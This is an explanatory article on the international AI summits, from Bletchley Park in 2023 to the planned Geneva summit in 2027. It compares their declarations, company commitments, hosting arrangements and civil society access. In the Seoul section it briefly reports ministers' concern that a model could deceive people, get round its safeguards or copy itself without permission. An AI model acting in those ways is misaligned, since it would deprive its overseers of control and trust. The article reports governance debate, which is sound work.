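# International AI summits since Bletchley Park: safety statements, company commitments and shared safety initiatives

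## The summits and the kinds of statement they produced

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in June 2027. Governments have issued a joint declaration at each summit so far, companies have made promises of their own, and the summits have led to several new organisations. None of the declarations or promises is legally binding, which makes it hard to say what they have changed.

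### Why the United Kingdom called the first summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to April 2018, before chatbots made it urgent, when a House of Lords committee proposed a global meeting in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted the meeting to focus on the ethical use of AI, and thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Successive governments then adopted what they called a "pro-innovation" approach. Existing regulators would lightly oversee the uses of AI in their own sectors, and nobody would regulate how the models were developed.

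OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened doubts about whether this was enough. Rishi Sunak's government responded by founding an AI Safety Institute and calling the summit, but it did not follow the European Union in regulating the development of the most capable models. Ritchie and colleagues also note that Britain had little leverage by other means, because it lacks American influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It could convene other governments without any of these.

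Sunak's ministers focused the meeting on "frontier AI". The UK government, in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), defined the term as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks", which explains the concern but only loosely identifies the systems. In practice, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. A frontier model of 2023 is therefore no longer one today. The countries at Bletchley feared both deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

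The roughly 150 participants did not all agree that these dangers should come first. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records calls to treat election interference, AI-enabled crime and discrimination with the same urgency.

### The sequence of meetings

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the research institute Carnegie India, reviews the four summits to date. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) describes the plan for the fifth.

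| Date | Host and place | Official name | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; chair's summary; a plan for state-led testing of new models; an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; launch of the UK AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, with a call for an international network of safety institutes; Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies |
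| February 2025 | France, Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet; ROOST, a non-profit that builds free online-safety software |
| February 2026 | India, New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit | Summit declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments from thirteen developers; Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (on access to AI resources); Global AI Impact Commons (a platform for sharing practical uses) |
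| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | None yet; the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

After Bletchley, the summits' official titles no longer included the word "safety", and the agenda widened. By New Delhi, according to Singh and colleagues, the organisers' main concern was getting useful AI to people who lacked it.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the 2027 Geneva summit while in New Delhi, and that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. According to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, the Swiss government will do without a meeting of heads of state and government to limit costs, and hopes for partnerships, specific projects and joint roadmaps. This suggests that Geneva may also depart from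 the pattern by putting less weight on a leaders' declaration, though it does not rule one out.

Some Swiss politicians want more from the summit. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column of 25 November 2026, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, asked for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, modelled on the rules for nuclear energy and large banks. He also asked for independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. Members of every parliamentary group have proposed a motion for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it, and the government has recommended that parliament accept the motion.

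### Five kinds of output

The summits' outputs have different authors, and ignoring them has different consequences. People often overlook these differences when they speak of "what the summit agreed", as if each meeting produced one agreement.

A declaration sets out views and intentions that governments endorse together. The host usually drafts it and the other delegations negotiate the wording, so it tends to contain what all of them can accept. It is not legally binding. A government that disregards it may face complaints from the others, but not a court case or an inspection. Most of the pressure comes before signing, when a government can hold out for changes or, like the United States and the United Kingdom in Paris in 2025, refuse to join.

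The host alone writes a chair's statement and doesn't need anyone's consent, so it can include ideas that had some support but might not have been agreed in negotiation. After Bletchley, the UK government reported that "multiple participants" expected voluntary commitments to eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. It also recorded suggestions that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that governments should test models early in training. The ideas are not attributed to anyone by name, so nobody is accountable for dropping them. A chair's statement commits at most the chair, and only politically.

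Chairs also have an interest in making a meeting sound productive. The British hosts opened their summary with an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", and Singh and colleagues repeat the claim in similar terms. The commitments described later in the summary are weaker. Participating countries committed to developing "appropriate" state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models where appropriate.

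Companies make voluntary commitments at the summits. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a company or a government, that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The host government and the companies typically agree on the text, and each company that signs is responsible only for its own conduct. The Seoul commitments dealt with severe risks from frontier models. In New Delhi, thirteen developers promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the distrust of customers, staff or officials. A company can also rewrite the policy it meant to use to keep its promise, without asking the other signatories.

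People outside government write open letters and communiqués, usually to sway the delegates or to object to the agenda. The signatories take on no obligations, and a government that ignores the letter faces only further argument. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, for example, the software foundation Mozilla published a joint statement in favour of openness in AI.

Much of that argument concerns open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, even if the training data and code stay closed. Outsiders can then study the model without asking permission, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. According to the UK government, delegates at Bletchley debated both sides of this issue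 and left it unresolved.

Unlike the various texts, a new institution or fund has staff or money. Its founders write its mandate and supply its budget, and the mandate binds the people who work there. The main examples are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain announced the first shortly before Bletchley, and the United States, Singapore and others followed. The British institute began with companies' promises to let it test models before release, so such a body need not be a regulator. Governments can also redirect what they have founded. Singh and colleagues record that Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutions survived, with more emphasis on national security. An example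 of a fund is the £80 million programme for AI development work in Africa, which the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced at Bletchley.

Some texts mix these kinds of statement. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and launched the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is not part of the summit series and is easy to confuse with the Paris summit statement of February 2025. Governments and companies signed the same document but made different commitments. In the full text, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose known risks and to set up ways to shut down models within their control. Policymakers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers,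 but they only "recognize the need" for clear law on liability for large-scale damage.

It is unclear exactly who signed. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine states and nine companies, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both report six states and ten companies. A report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, offers a likely explanation for the difference in the number of states. It names the same six signatories and, separately, eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting. France and those eight are the nine states on the Dutch list, so the ministry may have counted participants as signatories. This uncertainty would be unlikely with a treaty, because a depositary (a state or organisation chosen for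 the task) keeps the official record of who has joined.

### How a text without legal force can have an effect

An unenforceable promise may still change what governments and companies do. It could do so through shared vocabulary, deadlines, reputation or later law, each of which should leave evidence that an outsider can look for.

Officials in different countries cannot compare tests or align their rules until they use the same words to mean the same things. The word "frontier" passed from the Bletchley Declaration into the titles of the company commitments in Seoul and New Delhi, and the signatories of the Paris Call used it again in 2026. Its spread is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because the New Delhi commitments deal with usage statistics and languages rather than the catastrophic harms that first made the term common. Better evidence would be two governments, or a government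 and a company, applying the same definition to the same model.

A summit's fixed date and audience push participants to finish work they would otherwise put off. Seven leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before Bletchley opened. The timing suggests that the summit prompted them, though some of the policies might have appeared anyway. At Seoul, companies agreed to publish their plans on severe risks by the Paris summit. Deadlines also slip, and the in-person summit in France that the UK government had promised within a year of Bletchley took place after fifteen months.

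Journalists, researchers and rivals can use a public promise to hold a named signatory to account, but only if they check whether it was kept and the promise is precise enough to break. Many are not. Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changed nothing could plausibly claim to comply. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Reputational pressure is also strongest on those who sign. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments stayed out of the Paris Call, so nobody can accuse them of breaking it.

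The summits would have their most lasting effect through law. Legislators short of time or expertise can borrow definitions and procedures that companies have already accepted, and companies find it awkward to say they can't do something they have already promised to do. To show that a summit text influenced a law, one would need to show that the law resembles the text and that lawmakers probably would not have written it otherwise. It is not enough that the law came later. The EU's AI Act, for example, was already on its way when delegates discussed it at Bletchley, so the summits did not bring it about, though they might have influenced how officials later applied it.

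A voluntary text can also hinder legislation by giving ministers something to cite while they wait. Britain is the obvious case to examine, because it led in convening governments on frontier AI but left the development of frontier models unregulated at home. The government that took office in 2024 promised to regulate this development but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025.

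## Who hosts a summit, who is invited and who sets the agenda

The AI summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff. Most large diplomatic meetings grow out of an existing organisation. The UN climate convention, for example, has a secretariat that organises the annual climate conferences. The AI summits began without an organisation to run them and still have none, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Each host therefore finds its own money and staff, and largely decides who comes and what they discuss.

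### How a country becomes host

A government that wants to host says so early and sees whether anyone objects. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates both wanted the 2027 summit, officials told the Hindustan Times (2026) shortly before the result became public. An Indian official said that declaring an interest first was "like putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it". The first country to declare then negotiates with the others in line, and by this account the current host plays little part in the choice.

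Switzerland secured the 2027 summit over the course of a year. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, raised the idea at the Paris summit in February 2025. He saw it as a good way to position the country's universities and companies, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. In June the government announced that it intended to host and told two departments to begin preparing, as the Swiss Federal Council reported in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By late January 2026 it had secured the funding, but the final decision was still to be made at the Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Parmelin announced in Delhi on 19 February that Switzerland would host.

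It is less clear how the other governments consented. A Swiss official told the Hindustan Times only that there were "positive signals from many countries", which suggests that no one objected rather than that they voted. The Indian official may also have understated India's part. The Swiss government had written of "close collaboration with India", and it later said that Parmelin had secured Geneva as the venue when he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A candidate evidently wants the outgoing host's support, even though that host may not choose its successor.

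The Hindustan Times also reported an agreement that Israel would host in 2028. But Parmelin named the Emirates, the runner-up for 2027, which seems to have been given the 2028 summit instead.

Joint hosting has been just as improvised. Britain helped South Korea to organise the Seoul summit, and India co-hosted the Paris summit. The Swiss official called the Paris arrangement "a last-minute decision", and India did not ask Switzerland to co-host the New Delhi summit.

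### Invitations, drafting and handover

The host draws up the guest list. For the ministers' day at Bletchley, the UK invited 27 countries and the European Union. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. Velasco and colleagues record that Seoul had the same participants and again held separate meetings for ministers and leaders, with the leaders meeting by video. France then invited more countries and expected more than 90 in Paris.

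Switzerland wants the ministers responsible for AI, rather than leaders, to come to Geneva, and it will invite representatives of the earlier hosts. Rösti says this makes for more concrete discussions (cash.ch, *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*, 2026).

Only a few of the delegations invited to a summit negotiate the wording of its statement. Others contribute to the discussions, and some only attend. "Sherpas", the personal representatives whom leaders appoint to prepare a summit, do much of the negotiating. They try to settle differences over the host's draft before their ministers arrive. The UK published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, so the delegations must have agreed most of it beforehand.

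Rösti wants the Geneva summit to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, when the summit moves to the Emirates (Blick, *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, 2026). No previous host has planned its declaration as a draft for the next summit.

The summits have no secretariat, so a new host relies on texts, deadlines and whatever officials from earlier hosts are willing to pass on. Individuals have provided some continuity. Henry de Zoete, then the British prime minister's adviser on AI, led the preparations for Bletchley and was Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Deadlines that one summit set for the next have also helped, as Seoul's did for the companies' safety plans. Still, Velasco and colleagues warn that records and knowledge easily get lost when each host starts again with its own team. No one has the standing job of checking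 whether participants kept the promises they made at the previous summit, and a host with other interests can leave the subject off the agenda.

### How the theme followed the host

Hosts have had different interests. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit, wanted to draw attention to how fast AI was developing and the safety risks this brought, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper that the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) wrote for the government. The ministry describes Seoul as a more modest meeting and Paris as the first that did not concentrate on risk. France put "Action" in the summit's title and ran parallel tracks on topics such as the future of work, and innovation and culture.

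According to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, India changed the summit's title to "Impact" and its subject to development and inclusion. The Indian government also promoted the idea that "middle powers" could influence AI as a third force outside the traditional great powers.

The host's preferences do not fully explain the character of the Paris summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) connects it with the first hundred days of Donald Trump's second presidency and his administration's enthusiasm for deregulation. Any host in February 2025 would have struggled to win American support for a meeting centred on safety. In another sign that governments were moving away from safety, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. Still, a host that cared about frontier risks could have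 kept them on the programme, though nobody had the authority to require it.

On the last day in New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said that his government had not yet decided on a focus for the 2027 Geneva summit and would develop one with all those interested. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Schneider compares AI to engines, which thousands of separate technical and legal norms govern according to their use, and he doubts that a single institution or instrument could govern AI either. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that he and a colleague from the foreign ministry moderated a workshop of about 40 people in Zurich on 1 April. According to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026), the workshop was invitation-only, but the organisers also issued an open call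 for written contributions and sent the government a report on both.

In August the Swiss government chose a theme and two priorities for the 2027 Geneva summit: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the delegate in charge of coordination.

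These priorities are broad enough to fit almost any programme, so the government's interpretation matters. Rösti told a business forum in September that the government wanted above all to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies, and then to advance international cooperation. He favours as little regulation as possible.

Members of every group in the Swiss parliament, by contrast, want global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories went further and asked the government to use the summit to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposed that motion in November, though it partly shared the concern. It has supported the more general cross-party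 call for an ambitious summit. For now, Swiss domestic politics probably has more influence over the Geneva agenda than any foreign government does.

### A proposal for standing rules

Velasco and colleagues wanted to make the series less dependent on such accidents. Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 30 authors, including de Zoete, Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese researchers and two Google DeepMind employees. Not all of them endorse every recommendation. They wrote it before the Paris summit and considered the two earlier summits, Bletchley and Seoul, successful.

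The memo covers five elements of a summit's design. The last column of the table compares the recommendations with later practice.

| Element | Options | Recommendation | Paris, New Delhi and the plans for Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; rotation between regions; joint hosting | Regions take turns, and core members within the region bid two years ahead | Informal contest; a co-host in Paris but not in New Delhi |
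| Secretariat | Host with a small working group; core team kept on between summits; independent secretariat | Core team kept on, alongside the host's own staff | Each host relies on its own officials |
| Participants | Host's choice; membership by set criteria; core group plus the host's guests; all countries | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for a wider circle | Host's choice, with many more participants than before |
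| Agenda | Host; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; international steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, with a committee of core members | Host decides, after some consultation |
| Frequency | Yearly, with continuing work in between; roughly every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting of the core group | Intervals of about nine, twelve and sixteen months |

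The two-track idea is the most important of these. A core track would deal only with "advanced AI", which the memo defines as systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones available. Governments would qualify through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation. A provisional list has sixteen members, including the United States, China, the European Union, the UK, India and the United Arab Emirates. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. On a second, wider track, the host would invite anyone it chose to discuss how AI could serve the public. A host could then pursue its own theme while keeping frontier risks on the agenda.

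The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" to keep the core agenda steady from one summit to the next. The G20 works this way, and three successive presidencies of the Council of the European Union draw up a joint 18-month programme. For Geneva, the troika would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The hosts could pass on experience, and participants would have some idea of what was coming. However, the largest of the three may dominate, and a fixed programme is harder to adapt when the technology changes. Each host would also keep "final authority" over what its own summit produces, so a host with no interest in safety could follow the agreed agenda and still deliver very little on it.

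Practice has moved towards the memo in a few respects. The summits have become roughly annual, although the intervals keep growing. Governments knew about two years ahead that the Emirates would host in 2028. Switzerland is attempting some of what a troika would do by inviting the earlier hosts and planning a declaration that the Emirates can take further. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Rösti wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue.

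France and India did not follow the main recommendation. Their summits were as broad as the wider track, but had no separate core track with its own members and agenda. Switzerland has not announced a core track either.

Under the memo's rules, only core members could host, so Switzerland, which is not among the sixteen on the provisional list, could not have bid. This fits poorly with the memo's preference for neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend. The list also has no African or Latin American members, so regional rotation would have done little to correct the present pattern, in which every host up to 2028 is in Europe or Asia.

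### Complaints about access

Civil society groups objected to the guest list from the start. On 1 November 2023, the first day at Bletchley, twelve organisations and individual experts attending the summit issued a joint statement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories accepted that frontier models might cause harm, but argued that existing systems already did, such as those that set workers' pay or decide who receives benefits. They asked governments to prioritise regulating these established harms.

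They wanted regulators to enforce existing laws, and legislators to add mandatory independent testing, legal liability, means of redress and powers to impose sanctions. They wrote that voluntary measures had not worked. They also argued that regulators and researchers should set the terms of independent evaluators' access to AI systems, and that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".

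The signatories, all based in the UK or the United States, admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone AI affects. The British hosts had invited only a small part of civil society, and the groups feared that governments would treat a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI. The chair's summary reflected some of these concerns, but the groups had no part in setting the summit's agenda.

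New Delhi had a very different guest list but drew similar complaints. Alanoca and Okolo give attendance as 600,000 recorded participants, against more than 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, though the UK government's figure for Bletchley was about 150. The totals are hardly comparable, because New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, and most of its participants cannot have been involved in negotiations.

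Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the summit's openness but criticised how it was run. She said it clashed with the Lunar New Year and the beginning of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She also said civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies were there. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

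Karen Hao, a journalist on the same panel, was more concerned that companies were gaining control over what words like "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. A government may call itself sovereign while it builds public services on a proprietary model it cannot audit, and nobody is likely to point this out if there are no critics in the session. Alanoca and Okolo add that researchers and campaigners have organised their own events around the summits, including AI Safety Connect and a symposium on participatory AI research. People can meet at these events, but they don't gain a say in the official agenda by doing so.

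These critics are a fairly small group. Nelson and Okolo both signed the 2023 statement, and neither is neutral about the summits. But the timetable and the programme are matters of fact, and the critics' demands for Geneva are modest. They want a part in designing the agenda, dates that suit people from different regions, and help with visas and the high cost of staying in the city.

Switzerland has met some of these requests. The June date avoids both holidays, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications promises preparatory events and consultations open to civil society. Rösti has said he wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*.

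Corporate influence may be harder to limit. The main event will cost about 6 million francs, and the government is seeking private money to help pay for it. It says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. That rule is sensible, but a host that hopes to attract companies may be sympathetic to them whether or not they sponsor the summit. The summit will also run back to back with AI for Good, an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. According to Alanoca and Okolo, almost half the speakers at the 2025 event came from technology companies.

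### The case for a small meeting

Inviting more participants would not necessarily improve a summit's results. Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group can agree on something definite, whereas a universal meeting tends to agree only on what nobody objects to. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and only a few governments have jurisdiction over them. If those companies and governments do not agree to a safety measure, the consent of a hundred others will not make up for it. Countries with fewer resources already have a voice on AI at the United Nations, while the summits are the only forum devoted to the most advanced systems.

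There is some evidence for this. The companies accepted the Seoul commitments at one of the two smallest summits, and the signatories included developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. But Seoul also had hosts who cared about frontier risk and knew the subject, so the meeting's size may not be why the companies agreed. A small meeting also does not guarantee that the right people agree. The Paris Call came from one too, and some of the most important companies and governments stayed out of it.

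A small meeting also has a drawback that the memo's two tracks would make permanent. Companies would join governments on the core track, where the rules for advanced AI are discussed, while civil society would mostly be on the other track, discussing public benefits. The groups at Bletchley had asked for almost the opposite. A summit could keep the number of governments small and still admit independent researchers and critics to the core discussions. Companies have to be present to make promises about their own models, but they do not need a say in the agenda or more access than the people who would check those promises.

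## What the governments' declarations say and who signed them

Governments have endorsed five main texts at the four summits, including two at Seoul, where leaders and ministers issued one each. All are short and none creates a legal duty, so their meaning depends heavily on the verbs, which diplomats choose carefully. Governments "note" something to acknowledge it without approving of it. They "recognise" what they accept as true or important, and "welcome" or "commend" what they approve of. When they "affirm" a principle, they state a position without promising anything. Verbs such as "plan", "resolve" and "commit" refer to future action, but their strength depends on what follows, since a government can commit to a task with a date or merely to an aspiration.

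### Bletchley: catastrophic harm, and a resolve to cooperate

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, begins with AI that people already encountered in housing, employment, health care and justice. In it, the governments call for work on bias, privacy, fairness and human oversight. The declaration therefore covers existing harms, although the civil society groups that criticised the summit were right about its emphasis.

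The governments then turned to frontier AI, by which they meant the most capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could cause harm. They thought that harm from misuse or loss of control was hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and no later summit declaration contains the word "catastrophic".

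The strongest verb in the declaration is "resolve", which occurs four times. The governments resolved to work together on safe AI in general, to cooperate more closely on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research and to continue a global dialogue. Each would also develop its own policies according to risk, and they accepted that these might differ between countries.

The governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But they only "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about how they will measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline, apart from the hope of meeting again in 2024, and assigns no one to report on progress. Its main value was that the United States and China both signed a statement that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe.

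### Seoul: a general declaration and a detailed statement

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement. Leaders from ten countries and the European Union agreed the declaration on 21 May 2024. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and referred to a "broad range of risks", but did not mention weapons or loss of control. They recognised frontier developers' particular responsibility and "noted" the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. The annex covered cooperation between AI safety institutes.

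Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day, which remains the most detailed summit text on dangerous capabilities. They said a model could pose a severe risk by giving meaningful help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. It could also pose a severe risk by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

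The ministers also recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage these risks, and their increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed in their countries. This put some of the responsibility on governments but did not commit them to legislate. The ministers planned to share testing methods through their safety institutes. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, with proposals ready before the Paris summit. The plan for thresholds is the only undertaking on AI risk in the governments' declarations that sets governments a specific task with a date.

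The ministers used the phrase "we are committed" about making AI resources easier to obtain, AI education and supporting advances in the technology, but not in the section on safety. There they mostly used the verbs "recognise", "affirm", "encourage" and "plan". They may have found it easier to promise things that were popular and required few concessions.

### Paris: public-interest projects and one paragraph on safety

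The Paris statement of February 2025 partly records what participants had discussed and launched. According to the copy the Canadian prime minister's office released through the press-release service CNW (2025), the participants wanted wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, a better understanding of AI's effects on jobs and a smaller environmental burden.

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is more concrete on these subjects than its predecessors. It describes a new platform and incubator for AI projects in the public interest, which would support work on data, computing power, audits and training. It lists nine founding countries, including Kenya, India, Germany and Chile. The participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories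 to study AI in the labour market. They reaffirmed their commitment to starting a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had called for.

The statement has a three-sentence paragraph on safety. In it the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means the reliability of what people read and see. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. The signatories assigned no duties to developers, set no date for reporting back, and didn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They listed several international events at which they would follow up their commitments, but left out the next summit in the series.

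### New Delhi: voluntary tools for wider use

In New Delhi the governments organised their declaration around seven subjects, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Under most of the headings they state a general aim and then "take note" of a related voluntary product, such as a charter, a set of principles or a "playbook" of advice. They take note six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

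The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. In a passage on "secure and trusted AI", the governments instead recognised the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone can adapt. The collection may help officials who have to check an AI system before a school or hospital buys it. The declaration does not oblige anyone to contribute to the collection or use it.

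The governments set no deadline and arranged no review. They ended by saying they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week strong on investment but "thinner on binding commitments", and reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped for a real shift in how the world governs AI.

The counts of endorsers differ because governments kept joining. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when India announced the declaration on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to a ministry statement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Belgrade embassy's list falls between these two counts, with Bangladesh but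 not Costa Rica or Guatemala. It identifies the organisations as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The longest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), appears to have 92 entries, judging by its numbering. If those include the same two organisations, 90 countries have endorsed the declaration.

### The texts side by side

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
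|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | The same three, with most detail on safety | AI in the public interest, access and sustainability | Spreading the use and benefits of AI |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes, by that word | No | Yes, as "severe" risks from weapons and loss of oversight | No | No |
| Duties on developers | A strong responsibility for safety; encouragement to be transparent | A "particular responsibility"; company commitments noted | A "particular responsibility"; encouragement to assess and reduce harm | None; earlier commitments noted | None; voluntary industry measures recognised |
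| Access and development | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Narrower digital divides | Access to AI resources, education and joint research | A main aim, with a new platform and incubator | The central aim, through voluntary tools and platforms |
| Openness | Nothing on open models | Openness in safety research, in the annex | Nothing on open models | Support for open models, within national rules | Support for open-source applications "where appropriate" |
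| Deadline | None | None | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the list of 12 February 2025 | About 92, of which two are international organisations |

The number of signatories for Paris also depends on the list. The Élysée's first release has 73 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, and the last entries include non-governmental bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The Canadian copy, issued a day later, lists only governments and the two regional bodies, and adds Cambodia. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, so a few more seem to have joined.

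### China's absence from the Seoul texts

China endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement at Seoul. Chinese representatives did attend the ministers' session, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland were the only other Bletchley countries that did not join the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined it without having endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

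China's reasons can only be inferred. It had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, so it probably did not object to discussing extreme risks. But the Seoul ministers also planned to share evaluation data and agree on testing guidelines. This requires more trust between governments than a general expression of concern, and China may have been unwilling to go that far with the United States and its allies. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was outside the threshold plan from the beginning.

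### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom had endorsed everything at the first two summits, but both refused to endorse the Paris statement. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also been at Bletchley and are missing from the list in the Canadian copy of the statement, though one or more of them may have joined later. Their absence attracted less attention because they have less influence over the leading AI companies.

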